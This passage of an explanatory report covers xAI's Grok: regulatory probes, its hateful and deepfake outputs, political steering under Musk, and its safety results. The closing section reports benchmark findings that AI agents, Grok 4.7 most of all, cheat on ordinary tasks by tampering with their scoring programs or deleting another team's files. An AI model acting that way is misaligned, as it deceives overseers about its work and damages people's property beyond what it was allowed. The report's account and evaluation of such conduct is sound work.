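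The case has moved slowly. In February Ofcom (2026) set out its next steps and acknowledged that the Online Safety Act, the law behind the investigation, has limitations for AI chatbots. In October Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation, and no final decision is known. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also said that month it remained concerned about how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content, despite faster responses. This matters for Grok because xAI blamed extremist posts on X for some of what the chatbot wrote in July 2025.

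The British government also brought into force a 2025 law against creating sexually explicit deepfakes without consent.

The European Commission had already asked X about the antisemitic posts in September 2025. On 26 January 2026, it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to IT-Online, the €120m fine the Commission had imposed on X in December was for other matters, including deceptive design and a lack of transparency about advertising. India, Malaysia and the United States also began investigating the images.

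### Political steering or weak safeguards?

Deliberate steering best explains the May replies. xAI itself said that somebody had instructed Grok to respond in a particular way on a political topic. The company's safeguards were also weak enough for one person to get past its review process, but that explains only how the instruction reached the public.

Neither explanation alone accounts for the July posts. xAI meant to make Grok less "woke", and Musk had complained about a specific answer only weeks earlier. But it's very unlikely that he wanted Grok to praise Hitler the day before he launched its successor. He later said it was hard to steer between "woke libtardcuck and mechahitler". Better testing might have caught the problem before the public saw it.

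There is little reason to suspect political steering behind the images. Federica Fedorczyk, who studies AI regulation at Oxford, blames the design, arguing in *Expert Comment* that Grok had fewer safeguards than other AI assistants from the start and that its video generator had already made sexual deepfakes of celebrities. The weakness was therefore partly a choice, and more xAI's than its users'. Musk's own bikini picture advertised the feature just as requests surged, which makes it harder for him to blame the episode on other people's misconduct.

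The known political changes to Grok's prompt in February, May and July 2025 all favoured Musk's views or interests, whereas Grok's embarrassing left-wing answers mostly seem to have come from the model without any such instruction. This is better evidence of steering than the number of incidents. *No Grok No*, a commentary on LessWrong, saw a pattern by July 2025, remarking that "three (escalating) times is enemy action", but a careless company that keeps editing its prompt in a hurry would also have repeated accidents.

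Those answers also show that Musk's control is far from complete. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reported that in January 2025 Grok was telling users that Musk was not a good person, citing misinformation and labour practices at his companies. Grok has often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues. In July 2025 it told a user that the America Party, Musk's proposed party, would probably help elect Democrats.

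xAI's defenders can reasonably object that every chatbot reflects its maker's choices. "All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences," the computer scientist Jeremy Blackburn told Czopek. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers, even for some users who had explicitly asked for white Founding Fathers. Musk called this "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". Google paused the feature, explained what had happened and apologised.

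The objection is correct, so critics can't fault Grok merely for having values. They can still ask who chose those values and whether users know. DiResta argues for disclosure, including published system prompts with a history of changes and notice when a company adjusts a model by hand. xAI deserves credit for publishing its prompts, but its instructions to raters, which may matter more, became public only because a journalist obtained them.

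### Musk's political influence

Grok would be less politically important if Musk didn't also own X. He had engineers boost his posts to reach people who didn't follow him. He also gave priority to users who paid for verification, many of them his supporters. Slobodian and Tarnoff count at least 16 countries where he promoted right-wing movements or governments between 2023 and 2025. In Germany he backed the far-right party Alternative for Germany and appeared by video at one of its campaign events.

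Grok is part of this system because people use it to settle arguments on X and its answers draw on posts there. Its role may now be larger. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the European Commission is also examining X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. Slanted recommendations could be harder to notice than a strange reply about baseball, because users don't see the posts that are left out.

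The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the danger is already here. In *Elon Musk's terrifying vision for AI*, he called Grok 3 a propaganda weapon the day before its release and cited research in which biased AI writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning people about it didn't remove the effect. The research shows that a slanted chatbot could influence its users, but not that Grok has done so. Marcus's main example of Grok's slant was a single image allegedly from Grok 3.

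Musk's role in the Trump administration is less directly connected to Grok. In early 2025 he led the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Grok's "white genocide" replies appeared in the same week as the administration's decision on South African refugees. The timing suggests a possible link, but there is no documented request from the government. By July Musk and Trump had fallen out in public, so Musk's own politics explain that month's changes better than loyalty to Trump does.

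Less is known about Musk's part in the 2026 midterm elections. In October, the documentary maker Alex Gibney told Democracy Now! why he thought Musk feared a Democratic victory (*"Musk" Filmmaker Alex Gibney on Why Elon Musk Fears Democrats Will Win Midterms*, 2026). This report has no documentation of Musk's spending on those elections or of any attempt to use Grok to influence them.

### Grok's safety now

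Grok has apparently become much better at refusing dangerous requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers used jailbreaks. But the tests used single messages from an internal collection, and a determined user can keep trying over a long conversation. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) also reports that LatchBio, an outside evaluator that tests AI models on biology, found Grok 4.6 the best of the models it tested at refusing disguised hazardous tasks while still doing routine work.

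Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. SpaceXAI says in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) that the model has an entirely new set of safeguards and is the strongest it has tested on refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. On the company's own cybersecurity test, the model let through 3.3% of risky requests.

Grok 4.7 did badly on a different kind of test in December. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its tests of AI models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or deleting another team's files to free up space. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse, at 62.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%. The margins of error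 are wide, but far too small to explain the gap of 50 percentage points between Grok and Astra.

Gray Swan classifies cheating as a loss-of-control risk, the kind of danger Musk himself has warned about, so the result is awkward for him. But it measures how an agent behaves when given a task, not whether Grok will insult Jews, repeat Musk's opinions or undress someone in a photograph. The tracker lists harmful content and bias as separate risks, and a model could do well on those and still cheat, or do badly on them and not cheat.
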